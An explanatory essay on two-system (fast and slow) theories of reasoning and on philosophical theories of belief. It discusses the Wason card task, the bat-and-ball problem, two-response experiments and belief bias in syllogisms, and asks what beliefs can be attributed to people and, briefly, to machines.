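# Two-system theories of thinking and the attribution of beliefs and reasoning to people and machines

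## Two kinds of thinking and two accounts of belief

Two-system theories divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Many psychologists call them dual-process theories and have used them to explain errors in logic, moral judgements, stereotyping and people's willingness to share money with strangers. The theories also bear on an older philosophical question about what we should say a person believes when her quick reactions and her considered statements disagree. An attribution is a claim that someone believes something or reached a conclusion by a certain piece of reasoning. People constantly make attributions about each other, and now about machine learning systems, often without much thought about what would make them true.

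Mental arithmetic shows the contrast between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, observes that an educated adult can say in a split second how much half of $100 is. That is an example of Type 1 processing. Working out a 15 percent tip on a $64 bill is an example of Type 2 processing. Most people take ten percent, which is $6.40, keep that number in mind while they halve it to $3.20, and then add the two to get $9.60. If someone starts talking to them halfway through, they may well forget the $6.40 and have to start again.

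The distinction goes back to antiquity, but its modern form in the study of reasoning dates from the 1970s and the work of Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. In one of their puzzles, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and without a 3 would break the rule. Evans and Stanovich (2013) say in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that around 10 percent of people choose correctly. People typically choose A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule names those cards. Yet they defend their choices by appeal to the logic of the task. So two-system theories had to deal early on with people whose reported reasoning did not seem to be what led to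 their choices.

Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people have two systems of reasoning that run in parallel. In 1999 Keith Stanovich collected about a dozen theories and gave the labels System 1 and System 2 to their two sets of properties. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made these labels famous in 2011.

### What makes thinking Type 1 or Type 2

By 2004 Stanovich's list had grown to 23 theories, and their definitions of the two kinds of thinking were not all the same. Evans and Stanovich responded by cutting the definition down to a few features and treating the rest as merely typical.

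They define a Type 1 process as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger occurs, without direction from higher control. It also makes minimal demands on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. For example, someone who asks herself what she would do if the train were cancelled must reason from the cancellation without coming to believe that it has happened.

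| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; hypothetical thinking through cognitive decoupling |
| Typical | Fast | Slow |
| Typical | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Typical | Associative | Rule-based |
| Typical | Biased answers | Correct answers by the usual standards |
| Typical | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

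This matters for attribution because the typical features are the ones an observer can most easily see. A quick answer is some evidence of Type 1 processing, but people can also deliberate quickly and carelessly, and Evans and Stanovich count it as a fallacy to infer the type from the speed. They say the same about errors. Type 1 processing does well in what they call benign environments, which offer cues that people have had long practice in using. It does badly where such cues are missing, or where somebody else has arranged them for profit, as in the layout of a supermarket. A wrong answer therefore does not show that a person failed to deliberate, and a right one does not show that she did. (Critics doubt that the typical features go together even as often as the theory needs.)

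The definition of Type 2 processing also uses the idea of belief. Evans and Stanovich describe decoupling as the ability to distinguish supposition from belief, but they do not define belief, and their theory does not require them to.

They prefer to speak of two types of processing because talk of two systems claims more than most theorists can support. Evans had made the stronger claim himself. His *In two minds* (2003) described System 1 as old in evolutionary terms and shared with other animals, System 2 as recent and distinctively human, and the two together as essentially two minds in one brain. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008), he concluded that System 1 is not a single system, because some automatic processes, such as those of vision, are relatively old, while others, such as those of language, are much more recent. He acknowledged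 that a sceptic might conclude that "there is one conscious working memory system and everything else."

Evans and Stanovich more or less accept this. Their Type 1 category includes some regulation of emotion, specialised innate mechanisms, unconscious learning and habits that practice has made automatic. These processes need only share autonomy. On this view, a phrase like "her System 1 believes that the dog is dangerous" is misleading because it suggests a second thinker with its own opinions, when the theory describes only a mixed collection of processes.

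### Serial and parallel models

Theorists also disagree about the timing of the two types of processing. De Neys describes a choice between two trays of marbles, in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10 percent chance of winning and the large tray only 9 percent, but people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles.

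In a serial model, the person first thinks that the large tray has more red marbles, and this thought serves as a default. The person may then deliberate, compare the proportions and reject the default, or may never start deliberating. Evans calls such models default-interventionist, and he, Stanovich and Kahneman all favour them. In a parallel model such as Sloman's, both kinds of processing start as soon as the person sees the trays, each produces an answer, and the person resolves any conflict between them.

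Both models have a problem with timing. Evans and Stanovich object that in a parallel model the fast process must wait for the slow one before a person can notice a conflict, which loses the advantage of speed. Running both processes would also use scarce working memory on every trivial decision. De Neys agrees and raises a problem for the serial model that seems to me at least as serious. If deliberation starts when a person detects a conflict between the intuitive answer and the deliberate one, the person must already have deliberated to have the second answer. Adding a third system to monitor the other two does not help, because it could not compare their answers until deliberation had finished.

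According to Evans and Stanovich, an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and the weaker that feeling is, the more likely people are to reconsider. The feeling would not require the second answer in advance, so it avoids the circle. But it is a poor guide, since the same pattern appears on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. De Neys himself blames the circle on exclusivity, the assumption that a particular answer can come only from deliberation. Experiments on fast correct answers have given reasons to doubt this assumption.

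The order in which the two kinds of thinking occur affects which beliefs we can attribute to a person. Sloman took simultaneous contradictory beliefs as a sign of two conflicting processes. On his account, the person believes both that the large tray is better and that it is not. Evans and Stanovich reject the requirement that the contradictory beliefs be simultaneous. On their model, someone who reaches straight for the large tray may never have had the other answer, so it would be a mistake to attribute to her a suppressed belief that the small tray is better.

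### Believing that there is milk in the fridge

Philosophers use "belief" for an ordinary attitude, roughly the one people have whenever they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Suppose Nadia believes there is milk in the fridge. She bought it yesterday and has hardly thought about it since. What makes it true that she believes this?

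According to representationalism, Nadia has a representation with the content "there is milk in the fridge" stored in her mind and used in the right way. When she wants tea, she retrieves it, combines it with her wish for milk, and walks to the kitchen. The representation must also be ready for use in drawing conclusions and making plans, unlike a line of a song stuck in her head. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

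According to dispositionalism, Nadia's belief that there is milk in the fridge consists of what she is inclined to do, think and feel. She goes to the fridge when she wants milk, says yes when her flatmate asks whether there is any, leaves it off the shopping list, and would be surprised to find the shelf empty. For Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, having such inclinations is what it is to believe, whether or not there is a matching representation inside her. Older dispositionalists tried to describe the inclinations purely as outward behaviour, but this failed because behaviour also depends on a person's other beliefs and desires. If Nadia hated milk, she would not fetch it, however sure she was that it was there. Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists also count feelings and silent inferences.

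According to interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, Nadia believes that there is milk in the fridge if crediting her with that belief is part of the best way for an observer to make sense of her behaviour and predict it. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do: applying the laws of physics, working from what its parts are for, and crediting it with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly in light of them. An observer can use physics to predict how Nadia will fall if she trips on the way home, but physics is no practical help in predicting that she will walk past the shop without going in. The observer can predict that by knowing that she wants tea and that she thinks she has milk.

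Interpretationism and dispositionalism both treat belief as a pattern without specifying the mechanism behind it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, group them as "superficialism" and contrast them with representationalism. The main divide is therefore between treating belief as something stored and treating it as a pattern.

In the ordinary case the difference matters little, because everyone agrees that Nadia believes there is milk. In a second case, her flatmate tells her at breakfast that he has finished the milk. She says she will buy more, and means it. That evening she pours cereal into a bowl and opens the fridge.

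A representationalist can say that Nadia stored the new information without erasing the old, and that she retrieved one representation at breakfast and the other in the evening. She then believes both that there is milk and that there is none. The representationalist could also say that she opened the fridge out of mere habit, without drawing on any belief about milk. Schwitzgebel thinks that such contradictory beliefs are impossible, much as nobody can be fully extraverted and fully introverted at once. He would call Nadia's state an in-between belief, because she has some of the dispositions of a person who thinks the milk is gone and lacks others. A plain yes or no to the question of whether she believes there is milk would therefore mislead. An interpretationist may find that two descriptions of her make equally good sense of what she did that day. Dennett and Davidson both accept that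 in such cases there may be no fact about which description is correct.

One complaint against the dispositional answer is that it lists what Nadia does without explaining why, whereas a stored representation that she retrieves could cause her to open the door. Schwitzgebel replies that something inside extraverted people certainly explains how they behave, but it need not be an internal switch set to "E", and the evidence for a stored sentence behind every belief is hardly better than the evidence for such a switch. I think this reply is fair against anyone who assumes that the representation must be there, but weaker where experiments give independent evidence of one. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also deny that in-between cases give dispositionalism the advantage that Schwitzgebel claims.

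The two accounts also differ over what can have beliefs. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently good chess program has them, if the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and expects its opponent to keep a rook. Representationalists could once dismiss such examples. Mandelbaum, a representationalist, now thinks it is harder to dismiss language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. He and Ballarini write that if the representations inside these systems are complex enough, the systems might count as believers on more theories than philosophers used to suppose.

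### Three questions for each case

Nadia at the fridge is one of many cases in which a person's responses conflict, so it is unclear which belief or piece of reasoning to attribute to them. Her report is evidence, but the people who chose the wrong cards also gave reports, and the logic they described had probably played little part in their choice.

One-system and two-system theorists agree that some thinking is fast and some slow, but one-system theorists hold that the difference is one of degree, within a single kind of process. One way to test this is to give people a cognitive load, a second task such as memorising a pattern, which leaves less working memory for deliberation. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the load simply made a problem harder, answers should scatter at random, but if it blocks Type 2 processing in particular, answers should shift towards the one that intuition suggests.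 A one-system theorist can also expect this shift, by saying that people under pressure fall back on an easier rule, so the result does not by itself decide between the two accounts.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested a prediction on which the two sides differ. Each of 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. Sixty-seven participants were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to reflect and take their time. If deliberation is a distinct kind of process, more people in the reflective group should have used step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who preferred one stock to the other.

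The reflective group took much longer and chose better, but both groups used the same mix of strategies. In each group, the model that best fitted most people was a single network, in which the forecasts and the two stocks excite or inhibit one another until the network settles on one option. This counts against the idea that deliberation always brings in a different method. I think it is weaker evidence against Evans and Stanovich, who define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, because the forecasts stayed in view throughout and the task may have required little working memory. The intuitive group also had no strict deadline, so they could have deliberated a little.

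Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that two-system theories only redescribe the data. Evans and Stanovich grant that a conflict between two tendencies shows only that two things influence the answer, and they rely on further evidence, such as the effects of cognitive load. Even if that evidence is convincing, it may not settle what a person believes. Evans and Stanovich themselves say that rationality belongs to whole organisms. A person's face-recognition system, for example, can be efficient or inefficient, but not rational or irrational. If belief also belongs to the whole person, we could know that a Type 1 process led Nadia to open the fridge and a Type 2 process produced her answer to the flatmate, and still have to ask what she believed.

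## The bat-and-ball problem and fast correct answers

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so x + (x + 1) = 1.10 and x = 0.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

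Shane Frederick made the bat-and-ball problem the first of three questions in his Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005. Each question brings to mind a wrong answer that a little arithmetic would rule out. In the second, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets (five minutes, not 100). In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say how long it would take to cover half the lake (47 days, not 24).

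People do badly on the test. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) puts the average score for web samples and typical university samples at between 0.5 and 1 out of three. The bat-and-ball problem seems to be the hardest. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32 percent of people solved it, compared with 40 percent for the widgets problem and 48 percent for the lily pads problem. But results vary considerably with the sample and the setting. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* (2024) reports that students got 68 percent of problems of this kind right in an online questionnaire, and 87 percent when they had pen and paper.

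Many two-system theorists give a corrective account of the two answers, in which deliberation produces the right answer by correcting a wrong one. The sum of $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents, and Type 1 processing produces "10 cents" before the person has properly taken in the words "more than". Someone who stops there gives the wrong answer, but someone who checks it sees that the total would be $1.20, rejects 10 cents and works out the right answer by Type 2 processing.

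Suppose Omar says 10 cents and Lucy says 5. If the corrective account is true, we can tell from these answers roughly how each of them reasoned. Omar went with his first thought and either did not check it or checked it badly. Lucy had the same first thought, but doubted it and did the algebra, so we would be attributing to her a mistake she never voiced.

### The evidence for correction

Frederick thought that people who answered correctly had often considered 10 cents first. He based this on "introspection, verbal reports, and scribbles in the margin" (quoted in *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys, 2017). He did not say how many people showed these signs.

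Response times also seemed to support the corrective account. In a 2006 study by De Neys, people took much longer to give correct answers to several classic reasoning problems than to give the tempting wrong ones. But as Bago and De Neys point out, Lucy would also be slow if she started on the algebra at once and never thought of 10 cents. The timing difference is also unreliable. Stupple and colleagues timed 391 undergraduates on Frederick's three questions and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. Correct answers took longer than the tempting ones on the bat-and-ball problem, but not on the widget or lily pad problems. Some people calculate quickly, while others try hard without knowing the mathematics they need or spend the time finding reasons for the wrong answer.

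People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability tend to get problems like the bat-and-ball problem right. On the corrective account, this is because they have more working memory to complete the correction. But they might equally do better because they are familiar with algebra and have less to correct.

Experiments that restrict deliberation, such as by setting a deadline or imposing a cognitive load, give better evidence because the researchers change the conditions instead of comparing people who differ in many ways. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes, for example, gave one group two seconds to judge whether an argument was valid, and this group made more errors than a group with unlimited time.

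Such effects are small. De Neys cites a large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such restrictions lowered average accuracy across a wide range of bias tasks from 62 to 52 percent. He also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand of experiments on sharing and cooperation, where limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition shifted choices by 3.1 percent towards the generous option. Both effects are in the direction some two-system theorists expected. But accuracy in the 2020 study fell by only about a sixth, and it should have collapsed if correct answers needed deliberation and the restrictions prevented it. Either people still deliberated under the restrictions, or many correct answers do not require deliberation.

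### Asking for two answers

Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2011, in which people answer every problem twice. At first they relied on instructions to answer quickly, which people could ignore. Later researchers added a deadline and a load. The usual procedure, which Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, followed with 147 French speakers, goes like this:

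1. The participant briefly sees a three-by-three grid containing four dots and tries to remember where they are.
2. A problem appears. For example, a study included 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and one of the people in it, Person L, is funny. Is L more likely to be a clown or an accountant?
3. The participant has three seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind.
4. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four alternatives.
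5. The same problem appears again, and the participant can think about it for as long as she likes before giving a final answer.

The word "funny" suggests a clown, but accountants outnumber clowns so heavily in the problem that researchers count "accountant" as correct. To set the deadline, Bago and De Neys asked a separate group to just read the problems and click on any answer. They took just under three seconds on average, so a three-second limit should leave little time for anything beyond reading.

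There are four possible patterns of first and final answer. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Pattern | First answer | Final answer | Trials out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Wrong | Wrong | 60 |
| 01 | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| 11 | Right | Right | 28 |

The non-correction rate is the share of correct final answers that were already correct the first time. Here 36 final answers are correct (28 + 8), and 28 of them were correct from the start, so the rate is 28/36, or 78 percent. The rate can be high even when overall performance is poor. In this example, most people get the problem wrong, and only 32 percent of first answers are correct.

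On the corrective account, nearly all trials on problems like these should be 00 or 01, and the non-correction rate should be close to zero. Bago and De Neys tested this on 419 people in four experiments. One experiment used instructions alone, one a deadline, one a load, and one both a deadline and a load. On the clown-and-accountant problems, 56.7 percent of trials were 00, 30 percent were 11, 10.1 percent were 01 and 3.2 percent were 10, so the non-correction rate was about 75 percent. It was 88 percent on a second set of problems, in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises.

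Because each question had only two possible answers, a person could be right by luck. Bago and De Neys checked for this with control problems in which the tempting answer was also the correct one. On the clown-and-accountant type, people were right both times on 91 percent of control trials, compared with 30 percent of the others. Someone guessing would do equally well on both kinds of problem. People also tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next, and they were confident in first answers that they later kept.

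The results for the second set are less secure. First answers were right 46 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the share of "11" trials, in which both the first and final answers were right, rose from 35 percent with instructions alone to 50 percent with both restrictions. A little more guessing could have contributed to that rise, although performance on the control problems barely changed. The researchers also discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots, about 17 percent of the total in the strictest experiment. People still working out the answer are especially likely to miss a deadline, so the discarded trials may have included more than their share of corrections.

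Bago and De Neys (2019) then ran seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem itself, reported in *The Smart System 1*. People whose final answer was 5 cents had often given that answer at the start. De Neys lists other groups who found the same pattern on reasoning problems, and similar results for moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the finding to simpler tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. De Neys co-authored much of this work, so independent replications are particularly important.

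The two-response design also suggests a different interpretation of the correlation with ability. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer, but only at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. If that is right, Lucy's ability is stronger evidence that her first answer was correct than that she corrected a wrong one.

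### What starts deliberation

De Neys has a second argument against exclusivity, the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. He thinks that if exclusivity were true, people could not know when they needed to deliberate.

Sometimes the world tells them. If you hear that a new colleague is called Sue, you will probably expect a woman, and when someone mentions that the new colleague is a man, you will stop and think. But nobody tells Omar that 10 cents is wrong. Something in his own thinking would have to make him suspicious, and De Neys considers five proposals about what it could be. The circle described earlier defeats two of them, in which Type 2 processing or a third system compares the answers. The proposal that both types of processing always run together has the drawbacks of Sloman's parallel model. That leaves two:

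- **A light form of deliberation does the monitoring.** If light deliberation is enough to produce 5 cents, the answer does not require much effort after all. If it is not enough, Omar still has nothing to compare with 10 cents.
- **People never switch to deliberation unprompted.** This is consistent, and it explains why Omar stays with 10 cents. It does not explain how Lucy, on the corrective account, came to reject it without any help.

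The argument against light deliberation is weaker than the others. It assumes that people can detect an error only by comparing it with the correct answer, but Omar could add a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat and see that the total is wrong without knowing what the ball costs. If people routinely made a quick check like this, the proposal would not be circular. But people who say 10 cents apparently do not make the check, or do not make it properly, and a defender of the proposal would have to explain why.

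De Neys's own solution is to drop exclusivity. Type 1 processing can produce both "10 cents" and "5 cents", each with a certain strength between 0 and 1. The closer the two strengths are, the more uncertain the person feels, and when the uncertainty passes a threshold she starts to deliberate. He suggests this formula:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

U is the uncertainty, and I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. The table applies the formula to Omar, Lucy and a third person, Mei, using invented strengths and a threshold of 0.7.

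| | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Says 10 cents at once |
| Lucy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Says 5 cents at once |
| Mei, at first | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Starts to deliberate |
| Mei, later | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Stops, and says 5 cents |

Omar and Lucy are equally certain, although only one of them is right. According to the corrective account, everyone who solves the problem does what Mei does. Her deliberation changes the strengths of her intuitions, and it ends when one is clearly stronger than the other. If Mei had looked for an argument for a slightly stronger "10 cents" intuition and failed to find one, that intuition would have weakened and come closer in strength to the other, and she would have had more to think about.

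According to De Neys, the intuition that the answer is 5 cents comes mostly from practice, much as adults simply know three times ten, which they first worked out as children by adding tens. He admits that there is little direct evidence that this happens with these reasoning problems. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people one bat-and-ball problem after another, and most kept getting them wrong. But those who learned to correct themselves gave the right answer as their first hunch on later problems. This fits his explanation, though only a few people learned to do this.

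The formula is also provisional. De Neys wonders whether a clash between two strong intuitions should create more uncertainty than a clash between two weak ones, and suggests multiplying the formula by both strengths. But when a problem is entirely unfamiliar and prompts no intuition, both strengths are zero, so the revised formula would give zero uncertainty and the person would never start deliberating. The original formula gives the maximum uncertainty in this case, so she deliberates, as she should.

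### Objections to De Neys

*Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey's commentary on De Neys's article, distinguishes generating an answer from selecting it. Type 1 processing might generate both 10 cents and 5 cents but always select 10 cents, so only someone who deliberated would choose 5 cents. This form of exclusivity avoids the circularity because both answers are available for comparison from the start. The argument about switching therefore cannot refute it, and De Neys has to rely on the two-response experiments.

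Dewey accepts that those experiments count against strict exclusivity, but wants to keep a weaker version on which some answers are more likely than others to come from deliberation. Researchers who compare the two kinds of thinking, for instance by looking for differences in brain activity, first have to decide which answers belong to which kind. Bago and De Neys's results give a rough idea of how much the weaker version could help them. On the clown-and-accountant problems, people had changed their minds in about 25 percent of the trials that ended with a right answer and about 5 percent of those that ended with a wrong one. Changes of mind were therefore more common before right answers, but most right answers involved none.

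A defender of exclusivity can also argue that the fast answers were not really intuitive, because people might deliberate a little in three seconds, even while remembering a pattern of dots. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out. Two-system theories do not specify how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load would make deliberation impossible, so a defender can always ask for a shorter deadline. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), a study of how people judge reasoning, responded to the same difficulty by cutting the deadline from 6 seconds to 5.5 and replacing a pattern of four crosses with a harder one of five, to leave less opportunity for deliberation.

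De Neys replies that the older evidence for the corrective account came from the same kinds of restriction. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on that evidence, but a sceptic could reject both bodies of work. His stronger argument is that tighter restrictions typically leave the results unchanged. If leftover deliberation produced the fast correct answers, people should give fewer of them when they have less time and more to remember. This argument is harder to apply to someone who can do the sum very quickly. Lucy may see that ten cents are left over and halve them in about a second. Whether that counts as Type 1 or Type 2 processing depends on whether she needs working memory to do it, and we cannot tell that from her response time alone.

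Andrew Meyer and Frederick are also unconvinced. Their 2023 paper reports 59 studies, mostly of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 70,000 participants. According to Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they accept that people can solve such problems without reflection but doubt that most correct answers are reached this way. In Byrd's own research, in which people think aloud as they work, the rate of correct but unreflective answers ranges from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem, though people may reflect without saying so. Byrd also leaves open whether those who answered without reflection had solved the equation or used a shortcut.

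Errors offer another way to separate the two kinds of thinking. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, describe a model that treats exact, repeatable responses as a sign of analysis and scattered responses as a sign of intuition. This could be useful when people estimate a quantity, but it would help little with the bat and ball, because "10 cents" is just as exact as "5 cents".

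### What Omar and Lucy believe

If Omar's final answer is wrong, his first answer probably was too. In Bago and De Neys's clown-and-accountant problems, the first answer was also wrong in about 95 percent of the trials that ended with a wrong answer. But Omar may still have deliberated, since people also use deliberation to find reasons for what they already think. Byrd reports that when Meyer and Frederick told online participants that 10 cents was incorrect, nearly half of them gave it again.

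It is also unclear which false belief to attribute to Omar. Stupple and colleagues mention the proposal that people replace the problem with an easier one, in which the bat costs a dollar. In that case Omar subtracts correctly but is wrong about what the problem says. A representationalist would want to know whether he has stored "the bat costs a dollar" and is using it as a premise. We could find out by asking him the price of the bat. If he says a dollar, he has probably misread the problem, and if he says $1.10, he has taken in the difference but has not checked the total.

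To a dispositionalist, Omar's answer alone does not settle what he believed, because that also depends on what else he is inclined to do. Suppose a friend adds up the prices in front of him. If Omar laughs and says "five, obviously", he had only a few of the dispositions of someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and it would be misleading to say without qualification that he believed it. If he still insists on 10 cents after seeing the sum, he believes it in the full sense.

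We also should not say that Omar knew deep down that the ball cost 5 cents. People who say 10 cents are often less confident than people who answer a version without the trap, and on De Neys's model this may be because a weak intuition favours 5 cents. But for a representationalist, a belief must be available for drawing conclusions and making plans, and an intuition that only makes Omar a little less sure of himself is not available in that way. His behaviour also gives a dispositionalist little reason to say that he knew.

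If Lucy sincerely answers 5 cents and stands by it, we can say that she believes the ball costs 5 cents, but not that she first thought of 10 cents and rejected it. Even recording her first answer, as in the two-response design, does not quite settle whether she did, because she could have thought of 10 cents and dismissed it within the time limit.

Lucy's explanation may not settle it either. According to De Neys, people in one of these studies had to justify both the answer they gave under pressure and their final answer. They could usually explain a correct final answer, but often struggled to explain the same answer when they had given it under pressure. Lucy might say that she set aside the dollar and split the remaining ten cents between the bat and the ball. That would be a good reason for her answer and would show that she now understands the problem, but she may have worked it out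 only when someone asked.

If Lucy is right at once when the prices change, a dispositionalist has good grounds for saying that she knows how to handle problems of this kind, however much of her reasoning she can recall. A representationalist will also ask whether she has stored the relation between the prices or only a rule to halve whatever is left over. The relation and the rule give the same answer on every ordinary bat-and-ball problem, so we need a different problem to find out which she has stored. Suppose two identical balls and a bat cost $1.30, and the bat costs a dollar more than one ball. Each ball costs 10 cents, but if Lucy has only the rule, she will say 15.

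## Belief bias in judging arguments

Doubts like the one about Lucy's halving rule also arise when people judge whether an argument is valid, that is, whether its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Take this argument:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Most people accept this argument, but it is invalid. Suppose some cigarettes were cheap, and the expensive ones were the only addictive things in the world. Both premises would then be true and the conclusion false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, but people are much less willing to accept that conclusion.

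Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument, such as a syllogism, by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by whether it follows from the premises. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. The usual two-system explanation is that Type 1 processing quickly produces a judgment about the conclusion, while checking whether the conclusion follows requires Type 2 processing.

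### Measuring the bias

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates four short passages written like news articles. Each passage contained the premises of a syllogism, and the students had to say whether a given conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. Each student judged one argument for each combination of validity and believability. The table shows how many students accepted each conclusion.

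| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Three differences summarise these rates:

- The logic effect is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones: (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19 points.
- The belief effect is the average acceptance of believable conclusions minus that of unbelievable ones: (92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 65 points.
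- The interaction is the logic effect for believable conclusions minus the logic effect for unbelievable ones: (92 − 92) − (46 − 8) = −38 points.

Believability therefore mattered more than three times as much as validity, and the students told valid arguments from invalid ones only when they found the conclusion unbelievable. The results were less extreme in two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students. The logic effect was about 35 points in both, the belief effect was 39 and 50 points respectively, and the interaction was −29 and −23 (the last just short of statistical significance). In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, so they probably understood the task.

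The interaction has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps people accept a conclusion they already believe, and check whether the premises support it only when they don't believe it. Or perhaps they always check, but think they may rely on their opinion when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, as in the cigarette argument. A student who accepts that argument has skipped the logic if the first explanation is right, and has misunderstood what validity requires if the second is.

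Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said about their reasoning. In the second experiment, students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned the premises more often, while those who rejected it were more likely to bring up irrelevant information. These remarks may describe how the students reached their answers or may be justifications they found afterwards. They do not seem to reveal separate groups of logical and illogical students. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and 9 of the 16 who accepted the first also accepted the second, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

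In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that belief bias increased when people had to answer within a short time limit. Two-system theorists had predicted this, but like the effects of cognitive load, the result does not by itself rule out a single kind of process.

### Hesitation as evidence of logic

People often take longer over a syllogism when logic and belief disagree. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found longer response times and lower accuracy on such problems among 157 participants. Many studies also report that people who give the biased answer are slower or less confident than when logic and belief agree, which psychologists call conflict detection. This is surprising on the older two-system account, because someone who never checked the premises should have no reason to hesitate.

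Some psychologists, including De Neys, concluded that people have logical intuitions, meaning that Type 1 processing responds to the validity of simple arguments as well as to the believability of their conclusions. In an experiment that seemed to support this view, researchers told participants to ignore logic and judge only whether the conclusion was believable. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* that people were slower and made more errors when validity conflicted with believability. If working out validity always took slow deliberation, it should not have had time to interfere with a quick judgement of believability.

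### A cue that usually accompanies validity

Valid arguments tend to share other features, and people might be responding to one of those. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, looked at whether the parts of an argument match. Each argument in this table begins with the premise "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little."

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Parts match? |
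|---|---|---|---|
| John is hungry | John has eaten too little | Yes | Yes |
| John is hungry | John has eaten too much | No | No |
| John has eaten too little | John is hungry | No | Yes |
| John has eaten too little | John is full | No | No |

From the premises "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little" and "John is hungry", we can validly conclude that John has eaten too little. This argument repeats both halves of the opening premise. The reverse argument, from his having eaten too little to his being hungry, also repeats both halves, but it is invalid because John could have eaten too little and not be hungry, for instance if he is ill. Neither "John is hungry" nor "John is full" follows from his having eaten too little, so someone who responds only to validity has no reason to prefer the first, whereas someone who responds to matching will prefer it.

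In the first experiment, 202 students judged 64 arguments of varying complexity, and a cue on each trial told them to judge either the logic or the believability of the conclusion. Before training, when students judged believability, they accepted valid arguments an estimated 48 percentage points more often than the contrasting invalid ones. When all the arguments were invalid, they accepted matching ones 46 points more often than non-matching ones. Matching alone therefore produced almost all of the effect that other researchers had attributed to logical intuition.

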